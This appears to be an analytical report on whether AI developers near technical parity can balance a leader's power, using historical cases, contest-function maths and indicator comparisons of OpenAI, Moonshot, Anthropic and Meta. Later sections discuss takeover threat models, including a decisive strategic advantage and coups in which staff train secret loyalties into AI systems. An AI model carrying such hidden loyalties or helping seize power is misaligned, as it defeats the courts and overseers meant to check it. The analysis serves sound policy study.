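Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole countries. His 2024 book, reviewed by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that historians have paid too much attention to where inventions appear. Ding thinks a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through most of its industries. That takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

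Germany had outstanding chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes and machine tools across more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy. By the same reasoning, Ding expects the United States to be better placed than China to benefit from AI.

The reviewers find the history persuasive but have doubts about using it to make predictions. Drezner points out that it is hard to know in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that the benefits may take decades to appear. Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions help technology spread before looking at where it spread. Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States. Japan had about half as many people in 1990, so it would have needed about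 twice America's output per person to match the American economy, however well it used computers.

### Choosing the cases

In three of the five cases below, rivals with comparable technology ended up with unequal power. The other two seem to contradict the idea that a follower needs more than good technology. All five are famous, largely because their outcomes were surprising, and people rarely write about an imitator that matched a product and then did about as well as its inventor. The cases therefore can't show how often technical parity leads to equal power. Even in a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

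Small numbers of cases are more useful for tracing how something happened, especially when they include a hard case for the theory being tested. The Gillis chose China partly for this reason. China had foreign investment, extensive trade and a large espionage effort, so it should have succeeded in copying modern weapons if they were easy to copy. The five cases here are a less demanding test, and each has at least one rival explanation.

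### EMI's medical scanner

In 1973, the British company EMI introduced the United States to the CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The scanner's inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, but EMI's scanner business had collapsed by then.

Rivals could take EMI's scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976, so EMI had a major new technology to itself for only about three years. By 1978 another American company, Technicare, had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI left the business within eight years of the American launch, though it continued to receive royalties.

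Teece thinks EMI mainly lacked people to train hospital staff and service a machine far more complex than most hospital equipment. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. He thinks EMI could probably have got what it needed through a partnership with a company such as Siemens, but that it was slow to see the problem.

EMI's defeat had other causes too. In 1977 the US government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which sharply reduced the market. EMI also fell behind technically. General Electric's scanner could image the body in about five seconds, while EMI's took about twenty. So the followers had more than parity by the time they won, and better service can't explain all their success.

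### French and German tanks in 1940

When Germany attacked in the west on May 10, 1940, France had more tanks, and many of them were better. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counted 3,254 French tanks and 2,439 German ones. About 60 percent of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. The standard German anti-tank gun could rarely penetrate the frontal armour of France's heavy Char B1.

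But Germany had organised its tanks to move and fight together better than France had. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, with infantry, artillery and engineers trained to keep up with them. France scattered many of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. Most French tanks had no radio, and in many of them the commander also had to load, aim and fire the gun. German tanks reached the Channel coast on May 20, trapping the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on June 22.

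Historians disagree about how much of this was due to organisation. Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* that France lost because its leaders misjudged where the main attack would come and sent their best mobile forces the wrong way. He thought France could have won with the same army and better intelligence. Frieser gives more credit to German commanders who improvised and ignored orders to slow down. At Sedan, the decisive point, infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse in boats under heavy air cover, and the tanks followed.

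The fighting near Hannut in Belgium is a better test, because the French tanks there were organised differently. Two French mechanised divisions delayed two German armoured divisions long enough for a French army to take up its positions. This suggests that organisation mattered, though the French units at Hannut also had some of France's best tanks.

### British and German radar in 1940

Britain and Germany both had working radar when the Second World War began. Germany's sets were more precise in most respects, while Britain's main coastal network, Chain Home, used a cruder design that engineers could build quickly. By July 1940 Britain had about 50 coastal stations.

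Britain had also worked out how to use what its radar stations detected. Each station telephoned its readings to a central filter room, where staff compared them and removed duplicates. Some 30,000 volunteer observers tracked aircraft after they crossed the coast. Operations rooms combined the reports on large map tables, and controllers directed fighters to the raiders by radio. Britain could therefore keep most of its fighters on the ground until it needed them. Estimates vary, but from July to October Fighter Command lost about 1,000 aircraft and the Luftwaffe lost 1,700 to 1,900.

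Germany had no comparable national system, but it isn't clear how much one would have helped that summer. German radar on the French coast could do little to help bombers over London, because attackers needed different equipment from defenders. Germany had already used radar for defence on a small scale in December 1939, when it detected a British daylight raid on the coast and fighters shot down 12 of 22 bombers. Germany began building a radar-controlled defence against night bombers in the second half of 1940, and by 1943 that system was inflicting heavy losses.

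Historians also give other reasons for the British victory. British factories produced more than twice as many single-engine fighters as German factories did that summer. Germany's main fighter had fuel for only a few minutes of combat over London, and some naval historians think the Royal Navy would have prevented an invasion even if the RAF had lost. The case is good evidence that a control system can make modest radar very useful, but weaker evidence that Germany lost the battle because it lacked one.

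### A small nuclear arsenal

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had about 3,300, of which only a few hundred could have reached the United States. But American leaders could not be sure of destroying all of those in a first strike, and even a few surviving warheads could have killed millions. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an attack on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

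A state that only wants to deter an attack doesn't need to match its rival's arsenal. It needs some complementary assets, such as missiles or bombers that can survive a first strike, but not many.

The Soviet Union also withdrew its missiles from Cuba, so American superiority may have mattered. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states with larger arsenals were more likely to get their way in nuclear crises, but Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states coerce others at all. Both studies rely on few crises, and their results depend on which events the researchers count and how they judge who won. Deterring an attack and winning concessions are different kinds of power, and a small arsenal may be enough only for deterrence.

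### Google against the portals

When Google started in 1998, Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft already had far more users. Google's search results were better, largely because it ranked pages by the links pointing to them. By early 2009 Google handled almost two-thirds of American searches and Microsoft less than a tenth, even though Microsoft made the most popular browser, Internet Explorer, and usually set its own search engine as the default.

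Google overcame its lack of distribution with a clearly better product, so this was not a case of parity. Its rivals also helped it reach their large audiences, as Yahoo began using Google's results in 2000 and AOL in 2002. Yahoo replaced Google with its own technology in 2004, but by then millions of people knew Google and could reach it by typing a short address. Google could also expand gradually, because it ran on large numbers of cheap, ordinary computers.

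People still disagree about how much of Google's later success came from quality and how much from its deals to be the default search engine. Even Judge Mehta, who ruled against Google over those deals, found that Google had built the best one. Quality probably mattered more in the early years, when Google had few such deals, and distribution helped it keep its position.

### When missing assets matter

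The five cases suggest that a missing asset holds a follower back most when the asset is slow to build, specific to the technology, and needed in large quantities.

| Case | What one side lacked | Slow to build? | Specific to the technology? | Needed in quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMI, 1973–81 | Training and service staff | Yes | Largely | Yes, for hospitals across the country |
| France, 1940 | Radios, trained crews and more armoured divisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
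| Germany, 1940 | A national radar reporting system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1962 | An arsenal as large as America's | Yes | Yes | Not for deterrence |
| Google, 1998–2009 | Distribution | No, it could make deals | No, portals could carry any search engine | Yes |

These conditions come from the cases in the table, so their fit with those cases doesn't test them. Google's success also depended on the size of its quality lead and on how easily people could switch search engines. AI provides new evidence on which to test the conditions.

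Unlike a fighter's blueprint, which is useless without a factory, a file of model weights is already a finished product. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, so anyone with a connection of one gigabit a second could download them in a little over three hours. The Gillis' argument therefore has little bearing on followers that can download a model. It applies better to the chips that run the model, since China's difficulties with AI chips resemble its difficulties with aircraft engines.

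Training a competitive new model lies somewhere in between. It takes experience that published papers don't fully convey, but distillation and the quick reproduction of AlphaFold 2 suggest this knowledge spreads faster than the skill of making jet engines.

Chips meet the condition on quantity for most commercial work. Whether they are slow to obtain depends on the follower, since Anthropic can rent them far more easily than Moonshot can.

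Chips are much less tied to one company's product than EMI's service staff were, because the same chip can usually run models from many developers. They are close to what Teece calls a generic asset, which an innovator should be able to rent on good terms. But he assumes that many suppliers compete to provide generic assets, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Teece also warns that a partner with an essential asset may imitate the innovator and compete with it. Anthropic already rents chips from two companies that develop rival models, Google and SpaceX.

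Consumer distribution looks more like Google's situation, since a company can buy it, as Alibaba did for Qwen, or get it through a partner. But Google was clearly better than the portals when it challenged them. A developer that has only just reached parity gives people less reason to switch, even if it can pay for their attention.

The organisational changes that Horowitz and Ding describe are probably the slowest to make. A company has to retrain staff and redesign jobs before a model raises its output much, just as armies must change their training and doctrine. Users do most of this work and can keep much of it if they change suppliers. It may therefore give a country a lasting advantage without giving one to any particular developer.

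The condition on quantity doesn't hold for some dangerous uses, because an attacker may need only one working exploit. A follower with little compute could do serious damage, much as a small nuclear arsenal could in 1962. The comparison is loose, because software companies can fix a flaw once they know about it, while nobody had a reliable defence against a nuclear missile. Such a follower could threaten the leader's customers long before it could serve as many customers itself.

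Moonshot's next few releases could provide a fairer test than the historical cases, because observers can write down their predictions in advance. If the conditions are correct, Moonshot should gain users faster than it gains the capacity to serve them, and companies with spare chips should earn much of the money from running its published models. If Moonshot instead matched the leader's scores and then took a large share of the leader's paying customers within a year while still short of chips, the conditions would need revision.

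## Deciding how much parity a balance of power needs

A follower that will never match the leader may still be strong enough to restrain it. How strong it has to be depends on what it must be able to do:

- To expose wrongdoing, it needs evidence, legal protection and a model good enough to analyse what it has found. A few copies may be enough.
- To deter an attack, it must still be able to do serious damage after the leader has struck, as the Soviet Union could in 1962 with a much smaller arsenal.
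- To offer customers an alternative, it needs a comparable model and enough chips for the customers who want to leave.
- To defend itself, it has to protect everything the leader might attack, so it needs more as the leader gets stronger.
- To keep up over the years, it has to match the leader's growth in chips, money and research.

### Turning resources into chances of winning

Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, which converts two sides' resources into their chances of winning. In its most common form, a side with resources *x* beats a rival with resources *y* with probability

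*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The exponent *m* measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, Hirshleifer (2000) calls it the decisiveness parameter and applies the function to war, strikes, lawsuits and crime. When *m* is close to zero, the outcome is mostly chance, whatever resources each side has. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions* that as *m* approaches infinity, the stronger side becomes certain to win.

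The last two columns of this table give the resources that the weaker side needs, as a share of the stronger side's:

| *m* | Stronger side's chance with ten times the resources | Needed for a 10% chance | Needed for a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 91% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 99% | 33% | 58% |
| 3.42 | Over 99.9% | 53% | 73% |

If a one-in-four chance of losing is enough to deter the leader, a follower needs only a ninth of the leader's resources when *m* is 0.5 but more than half when *m* is 2.

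A follower that only wants to survive needs less parity, because a draw is enough. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the function that allows for draws by adding a constant to the denominator. Suppose that *m* is 1, the leader has 10 units of resources, the follower has 1, and the constant is 11. The leader then wins 45 percent of the time, the follower wins 5 percent, and half of the contests end in a draw, so the follower survives 55 percent of the time.

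The function above depends on the ratio between the two sides. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative that depends on the difference:

1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*))),

where *k* does the job of *m*. An example in Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, shows how the two forms differ. In the ratio form, 2 fighters against 1 have the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. In the difference form, they have the same odds as 1,001 against 1,000. A side with no resources at all also keeps some chance in the difference form. Hirshleifer thought this form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, who can't find and seize everything.

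The choice between the forms can reverse a forecast. In the earlier example, the leader grows from 1 million to 3 million H100e and the follower from 100,000 to 400,000. In the ratio form with *m* at 1, the follower's chance of winning rises from 9 to 12 percent. If the difference form also starts at 9 percent, it falls to about 0.1 percent, because the absolute gap has nearly tripled.

### Lanchester's square law

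During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a kind of battle in which numbers count for far more than quality. Every soldier can see and shoot at any enemy, so each side loses soldiers at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how well they shoot:

d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*,

where *a* is the effectiveness of each of *x*'s soldiers and *b* that of *y*'s. It follows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. If 2,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones to the end, the larger army destroys the smaller and loses only about 270. The smaller army would need soldiers four times as effective to fight it to a draw. By the same law, a follower with a tenth as many copies would need each copy to be 100 times as effective.

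The law assumes that all soldiers are in range, that they switch at once from dead targets to living ones, and that nobody retreats or sends reinforcements. It fails if soldiers can't see their targets, as when an army shells a forest where guerrillas are hiding. A larger hidden force then has more soldiers for the shells to hit, and Lanchester's linear law applies, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers. Under that law, the army of 1,000 would need to be only twice as effective.

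Lanchester's equations leave nothing to chance, so the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer treats them as the case in which *m* is infinite, so the square in Lanchester's law does not mean that *m* is 2. Hwang warns that the equations can mislead because they approximate a random process, and do so badly when the two sides are nearly equal.

Researchers have fitted Lanchester's equations to the battle of Iwo Jima, but fitting a past battle is much easier than predicting the next one. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, the defence scholar Stephen Biddle says nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule that attackers need three times as many troops as defenders.

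### Estimates from real battles

Hwang estimated *m* from two sets of battles. The estimate was 0.70 for 315 battles from seventeenth-century European wars (95 percent confidence interval about 0.5 to 0.9) and 3.42 for 188 engagements from the Second World War (about 2.1 to 4.7). All else equal, an army with twice its enemy's resources would win 62 percent of the time at the seventeenth-century value and 91 percent at the Second World War value. The ratio form fitted the older battles better than the difference form did.

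The contrast may reflect how strength was measured more than how war has changed. Hwang counted soldiers for the older battles, but the Second World War records give only a ratio of "combat power", which includes more than headcount. A better measure of strength predicts winners better, which raises the estimate of *m* even if superior strength is no more decisive than before. Historians who knew who had won also made some of the judgments behind such records.

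A bad measure can hide the effect of power almost completely. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of states' military capabilities was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of military disputes. They used machine learning to build a far better measure from the same data. A simple ratio of two AI developers' chips could be just as poor a measure of their relative power.

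Jia and colleagues found few attempts to estimate contest functions in any field. One difficulty is that winning affects effort. Basketball coaches rest their best players once a game is decided, which makes the stronger team look less dominant than it is. Among AI developers, the bias would probably be in the opposite direction. A developer that wins customers can buy more chips, so a study that compared chips with market success would overstate how much chips contribute to that success.

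### Where a lead in AI would be decisive

For contests fought with AI, any value of *m* is mostly guesswork, but the kind of work gives some clues.

An attacker looking for software flaws needs to find only one that is still unfixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, a defender with plenty of compute has fixed 95 percent of them, and an attacker with few chips has a 5 percent chance of finding any given flaw. If the two searches are independent, the attacker has a 22 percent chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. Across 20 such programs, the chance is over 99 percent. The real chances are probably lower, because similar models tend to find the same flaws and the defender will have fixed the easy ones. A follower with few chips would find it much harder to defend its own systems against the leader.

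In persuasion, *m* is probably below 1 once both sides can reach the audience, since people have limited time and a hundredth message adds little to the first ten. Economists have long applied contest functions to advertising and election campaigns, but that work doesn't establish the value of *m* for chatbots. If one company decides which assistant people see, a rival may not reach them at all, however many copies of its own assistant the rival can run.

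A large advantage in copies can become a much smaller advantage in research speed. In the earlier example, where copies must do some steps of a project in order, 400 copies finished only about 1.4 times as fast as 20. Even with an *m* of 3, which means speed matters a great deal, the leader would finish first only 74 percent of the time. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, the leader would almost always finish first.

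In production, a leader's advantage usually doesn't eliminate the follower's output. A leader running ten times as many equally good AI copies as the follower would produce 91 percent of the two developers' combined output, but the follower's customers would still get the other 9 percent.

Numbers may matter most in military operations where machines can destroy one another. A swarm of drones that share information about targets nearly meets Lanchester's assumptions, though hidden forces and jammed communications would weaken the advantage of numbers. Hwang's Second World War estimate is the closest evidence, but it is based on human armies. A model that only helps staff plan or sort intelligence changes the effectiveness of a state's existing forces, so the ratio of two developers' compute is a poor measure of the ratio of the forces they supply.

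### Whether rivals would check one another

Optimists such as Sacks and Srinivasan expect that if several developers have strong models, they will limit what any one developer can do. If one developer used its model to break into other companies' systems, defenders could use a rival's model to find and repair the flaws it exploited. If a developer raised its prices or slanted its model's answers, customers could leave. Where *m* is low, these checks can work even if the rivals are far from equal.

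In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains how they could fail. He calls a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI is progressing. If the leader's AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a project six months behind would not have begun that jump by the time the leader finished it. The ratio of effective resources could then be so large that the leader would win at almost any value of *m*.

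A transition that took years would give followers time to respond. The leader would need factories, robots or many cooperative people to turn better ideas into control of territory. States with nuclear weapons could also threaten the leader before it was ready. These obstacles make a sudden takeover harder, but they protect followers only if someone notices in time what the leader is doing.

A small group could also seize power without defeating any rival developer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who try to take over a state have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace many of those soldiers and officials. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or a developer's staff might train a secret loyalty into them. In either case, the group's opponents are its own country's courts, legislature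 and armed forces, so another company's equally good model helps only if those institutions can use it.

Competition among AI developers can remove the check that one developer's refusal places on a government. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon soon found other suppliers. A refusal has more force when no other supplier can do the work, or when every supplier insists on the same limits.

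Finally, a leader could outgrow its rivals peacefully. If one economy grows 30 percent a year and another of the same size grows 20 percent, the first will be about twice as large after ten years and eleven times as large after thirty. The gap widens much faster if growth speeds up with size. Suppose that each side's growth rate is proportional to its own size and that the follower starts at 90 percent of the leader's size. The leader will be about twice as large as the follower once it has grown tenfold, and twelve times as large once it has grown a hundredfold.

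That example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that neither side runs short of anything. Both assumptions are doubtful, since followers copy leaders and chips are limited. But the example shows that a balance of power can disappear without anyone breaking a law or attacking a rival.

### Coalitions of followers and government oversight

Followers can pool their resources against a leader. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI together had 2.81 million H100e, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million. If *m* is 1, the three together would have a 62 percent chance of winning a contest with OpenAI.

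But they would have to act together. If compute behaved like soldiers under Lanchester's square law, the three would easily beat OpenAI as one force, but if OpenAI fought them one at a time, it would defeat all three and have about 480,000 H100e left. Real developers don't destroy one another's chips, but a leader can still deal with followers separately, for example by offering one of them a lucrative contract.

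Partners also tend to commit less than they could. According to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, the political scientists Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay argue that a military coalition is weaker than the sum of its members, because each has reason to let the others do the fighting. If each of the three developers committed only half its compute, their chance would fall from 62 to 45 percent. SpaceXAI would also have power over one of its partners, Anthropic, because it is Anthropic's landlord.

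A government can restrain the leading developer without matching its compute, because it can inspect the company, fine it or order it to shut down a data centre. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking models for secret loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most powerful ones. Inspectors would need skilled staff and good models of their own to do this well. The government also needs checks on its own power, since its own leaders might be the ones who take control. Those checks would have to include courts, as shown by Judge Lin's finding that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism.

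### Equal rivals can still be dangerous

Parity can make rivals race harder. Suppose that two developers compete for a prize worth *V*, that *m* is 1, and that each spends whatever maximises its expected gain. Each spends *V*/4 if both get the same strength per dollar, but only about *V*/12 if one gets ten times as much, so equal rivals spend about three times as much. If *m* were 2, equal rivals would together spend *V*. In AI, they might also save time by cutting safety tests.

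Hirshleifer showed that when success depends on the ratio of two rivals' efforts, they can never both settle at spending nothing, because the smallest effort by one would win it the whole prize. They can both settle there when success depends on the difference between their efforts, provided that a small advantage brings only a small gain. Agreements to slow down should therefore be easier to keep where a short lead is worth little.

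Scholars still disagree about whether parity between states or the dominance of one state is more likely to trigger military disputes, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025).

Having more holders of dangerous models also creates more chances of misuse. If each holder independently had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 10 percent with five holders and 33 percent with twenty. A follower that reached parity by distilling the leader's model may also have copied some of that model's faults, which would make the follower less able to catch them.

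Rivals may also collude. Two developers that held all the strong models could raise prices together or keep quiet about each other's safety problems. Competition law forbids some agreements of this kind, but it could also hinder trailing developers that wanted to cooperate against a dangerous leader.

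## Combining the indicators in two worked comparisons

Evidence on all eight factors fits on one worksheet. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a free database of developers' revenue, funding, staff, users and computing costs, can supply evidence for several lines. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) states that Epoch AI updates the download daily, but the newest figure for a given company may be months old.

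| Factor | Indicator | Best public source | How often updated | How it misleads | Reported by the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores | Success on private tests run by one evaluator | CAISI, AISI | When a notable model appears | The test may be too easy, or the conditions unequal | Often |
| Harness | Cost per solved task, in a shared harness and in each developer's own | Independent studies | Irregularly | Studies soon describe outdated models | Often |
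| Copies | H100e in use | Epoch AI | Year-end figures, published months later | Leaves out memory and efficiency | Rarely |
| Consumers | Active users and completed tasks | Developers; QuestMobile for China | Monthly to irregularly | Companies count different periods and products | Usually |
| Businesses | Quarterly sales and number of large customers | Stock-market filings, then press reports | Quarterly for listed companies | Developers count cloud sales differently | Yes |
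| Armed forces | A working copy on a named classified network | Court records, contract notices, officials | Irregularly | An agreement isn't use | Partly |
| Data from use | Interactions the developer may train on | Developers' terms and message counts | Irregularly | Most messages contain no feedback | Yes |
| Speed of scaling | Yearly growth in spending on compute | Epoch AI | Irregularly | Past growth may not continue | Partly |

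The indicators with the most data aren't always the most informative. Epoch AI has 74 revenue reports but only 14 reports of compute spending, and only 9 of its 51 usage reports give the number of daily messages.

Both comparisons use the end of September 2026 as their date because the latest comparable revenue and user figures are from around then. Figures from other times are dated separately. For example, OpenAI's message count is from August 2025 and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

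### OpenAI and Moonshot

| Factor | OpenAI | Moonshot | Moonshot ÷ OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores | GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra since September | Kimi K3, ahead of Sol on some tests | Near 1 on some tests in July; unknown against Astra |
| Harness | Codex | Kimi Code | Unknown |
| Copies | 1.74 million H100e (December 2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consumers | Over 1.2 billion weekly users (autumn) | 7.3 million monthly users in China (June) | About 0.006, from different dates |
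| Businesses (total revenue) | Run rate of almost $50 billion | Recurring revenue of $1 billion a year (October) | 0.02 |
| Armed forces | Agreement covering classified networks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data from use | Over 3 billion messages a day (August 2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Speed of scaling | Compute spending tripling each year | Unknown | Unknown |

The first line is weaker evidence than it looks, because its scores compare combinations of model and harness, and one of the two competitors, Moonshot AI, did the testing. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, shows that Moonshot ran K3 and Sol in different harnesses on at least two benchmarks. On one of them, PostTrainBench, it also used Nvidia's H20 chips instead of the H100s used in the official test.

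OpenAI's revenue figure replaces the $70 billion that reporters gave in late September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the figure nine days after her first report. Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported* relays the Financial Times' explanation that investors, in an attempt to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic, had added revenue from cloud partners' sales that OpenAI doesn't receive. So cloud sales, rather than unbilled contracts, account for most of the roughly $20 billion difference between the two run rates.

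If the investors estimated it well, the $70 billion is still useful because it is closer to what customers spend on OpenAI's models, while the $50 billion is closer to what OpenAI can spend on chips. Since April 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns by hosting its models.

Moonshot's figure comes from unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. They said that recurring revenue had risen from $300 million in June and would reach $2 billion by December. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion at a yearly rate, so the ratio of Moonshot's revenue to OpenAI's nearly doubled over the summer, from 0.011 to 0.02.

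Moonshot's compute is unknown, but its funding gives a sense of scale. It raised more than $2 billion in May, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). At $2 an hour for each H100e, about what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, $2 billion would rent about 114,000 H100e for a year, or 7 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Moonshot may have spent much less than $2 billion on chips, or more if it also used money from other rounds.

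### Anthropic and Meta

| Factor | Anthropic | Meta | Meta ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores | Claude, at or near the frontier | No competitive model in 2025; Muse models since April | Unknown |
| Harness | Claude Code | Unknown | Unknown |
| Copies | 1.19 million H100e (December 2025) | 1.00 million for the laboratory, about 2 million owned by the whole company | 0.84 or about 1.7 |
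| Consumers | Worldwide total unknown | Over 1 billion monthly users of Meta AI (October 2025) | Unknown, probably far above 1 |
| Businesses | $17.0 billion in sales, third quarter | Revenue from selling AI unknown | Unknown, probably far below 1 |
| Armed forces | Pentagon removing Claude | Not in the May agreements for classified networks | Unknown |
| Data from use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
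| Speed of scaling | Compute spending quadrupling each year | Unknown | Unknown |

The compute comparison here depends on whether "Meta" means the whole company or only its laboratory. The median estimate for Meta's laboratory was slightly lower than Anthropic's, but the error ranges overlap so much that Anthropic had only about a two in three chance of being ahead. Meta could have closed the gap between the medians by moving about a tenth of its chips to the laboratory.

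Claude has few consumer users compared with the largest assistants. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 5.4 percent of American internet users will use it in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. But *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in a year. Meta has no comparable revenue figure because it earns money from AI mostly by selling better-targeted advertisements and doesn't say how much of its income comes from AI.

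Anthropic's hold on business customers also has weak points. Its five largest customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). That is about $8.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and also compete with it. Growing quickly is expensive too. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes the change to compute bought on short terms.

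In September, Anthropic was stronger at work inside companies and Meta at reaching the public. The table doesn't show how to weigh one strength against the other.

### How the method of combining changes the result

Anyone who wants a single number has to choose a formula. Suppose that a follower has 0.95 of the leader's score, 0.1 of its compute and 0.02 of its revenue. The last ratio is Moonshot's; the other two are assumptions. The table also shows what happens if one ratio improves:

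| Method | Result | If 0.02 doubles to 0.04 | If 0.95 rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

By the arithmetic mean, closing the last 5 percent of the gap in scores helps the follower more than doubling its revenue does, but doubling revenue helps more by the other two methods.

All three belong to one family, the power mean of *n* ratios:

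((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The power mean equals the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity. The lower *p* is, the less strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another.

The arithmetic mean suits factors that can replace one another, such as owned and rented chips, but only with the right weights. Suppose the leader rents 900,000 H100e and owns 100,000, while the follower rents 90,000 and owns 95,000. The follower has 0.1 times the leader's rented chips and 0.95 times its owned chips, and the unweighted average of these ratios is 0.53. In total, however, the follower has 185,000 H100e to the leader's 1,000,000, a ratio of 0.185. Weighting each ratio by its share of the leader's total also gives 0.185.

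The minimum suits factors that are all needed in fixed proportions. For example, a developer needs both customers and chips to sell its service, and whichever runs out first sets the limit. At Moonshot in July, chips ran out first. The geometric mean is an intermediate choice. A shortage lowers it, but strength elsewhere can partly offset the shortage unless one of the ratios is zero.

Capability, copies and connections roughly multiply, so the product of their ratios gives the follower's work as a fraction of the leader's. With the same three ratios, that would be 0.0019, or about one five-hundredth. The geometric mean is the cube root of this product, so it ranks developers in the same order but doesn't measure how much work they do.

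The choice of method for combining the indicators can affect the result more than the missing data does. If Moonshot's compute were anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1 of OpenAI's, the arithmetic mean would lie between 0.33 and 0.36, the geometric mean between 0.06 and 0.12, and the minimum between 0.01 and 0.02.

Comparing Anthropic and Meta shows another problem with averages. Suppose Meta had ten times Anthropic's reach and a tenth of its business sales. The arithmetic mean of Meta's ratios to Anthropic is 5.05, but so is the mean of Anthropic's ratios to Meta, so each company appears about five times as powerful as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, which removes the contradiction but makes the companies look equal and hides their different strengths. For this pair, it is better to keep the indicators separate.

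### Existing composite measures

The best-known index of this kind ranks countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford University, compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, with weights chosen by a panel of experts. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists the groups as research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. The indicators include journal publications, private investment and AI laws passed. Several of these may benefit a country without giving any developer more power.

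Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* explains that users can change the weights. The ranking is sensitive to such choices. *US tops 2025 AI rankings*, an article on the minor news site Aigazine, reports that the United States leads the main ranking but scores only 27.29 per head, compared with 46.84 for Luxembourg.

Aigazine also says the tool converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100, giving the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and then takes weighted averages. This scaling would not work for comparing two developers, because one would always get 100 and the other 0, whether the gap was 5 percent or fiftyfold. Weighted averages also let a high score in one group offset a very low one in another.

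WITSA (2026), a technology industry association, has a similar index that covers 105 economies and uses 83 indicators. A strong national score on either index doesn't show which company could use the country's resources.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, comes closer because it scores a single developer. It argues that benchmark leads fade within months while switching costs persist, and it gives Anthropic 8.0 for "compute independence". Anthropic's main suppliers are also its rivals, so PitchBook may be rewarding Anthropic for having several suppliers to choose from. A score meant to help price shares will also favour profit over other kinds of influence.

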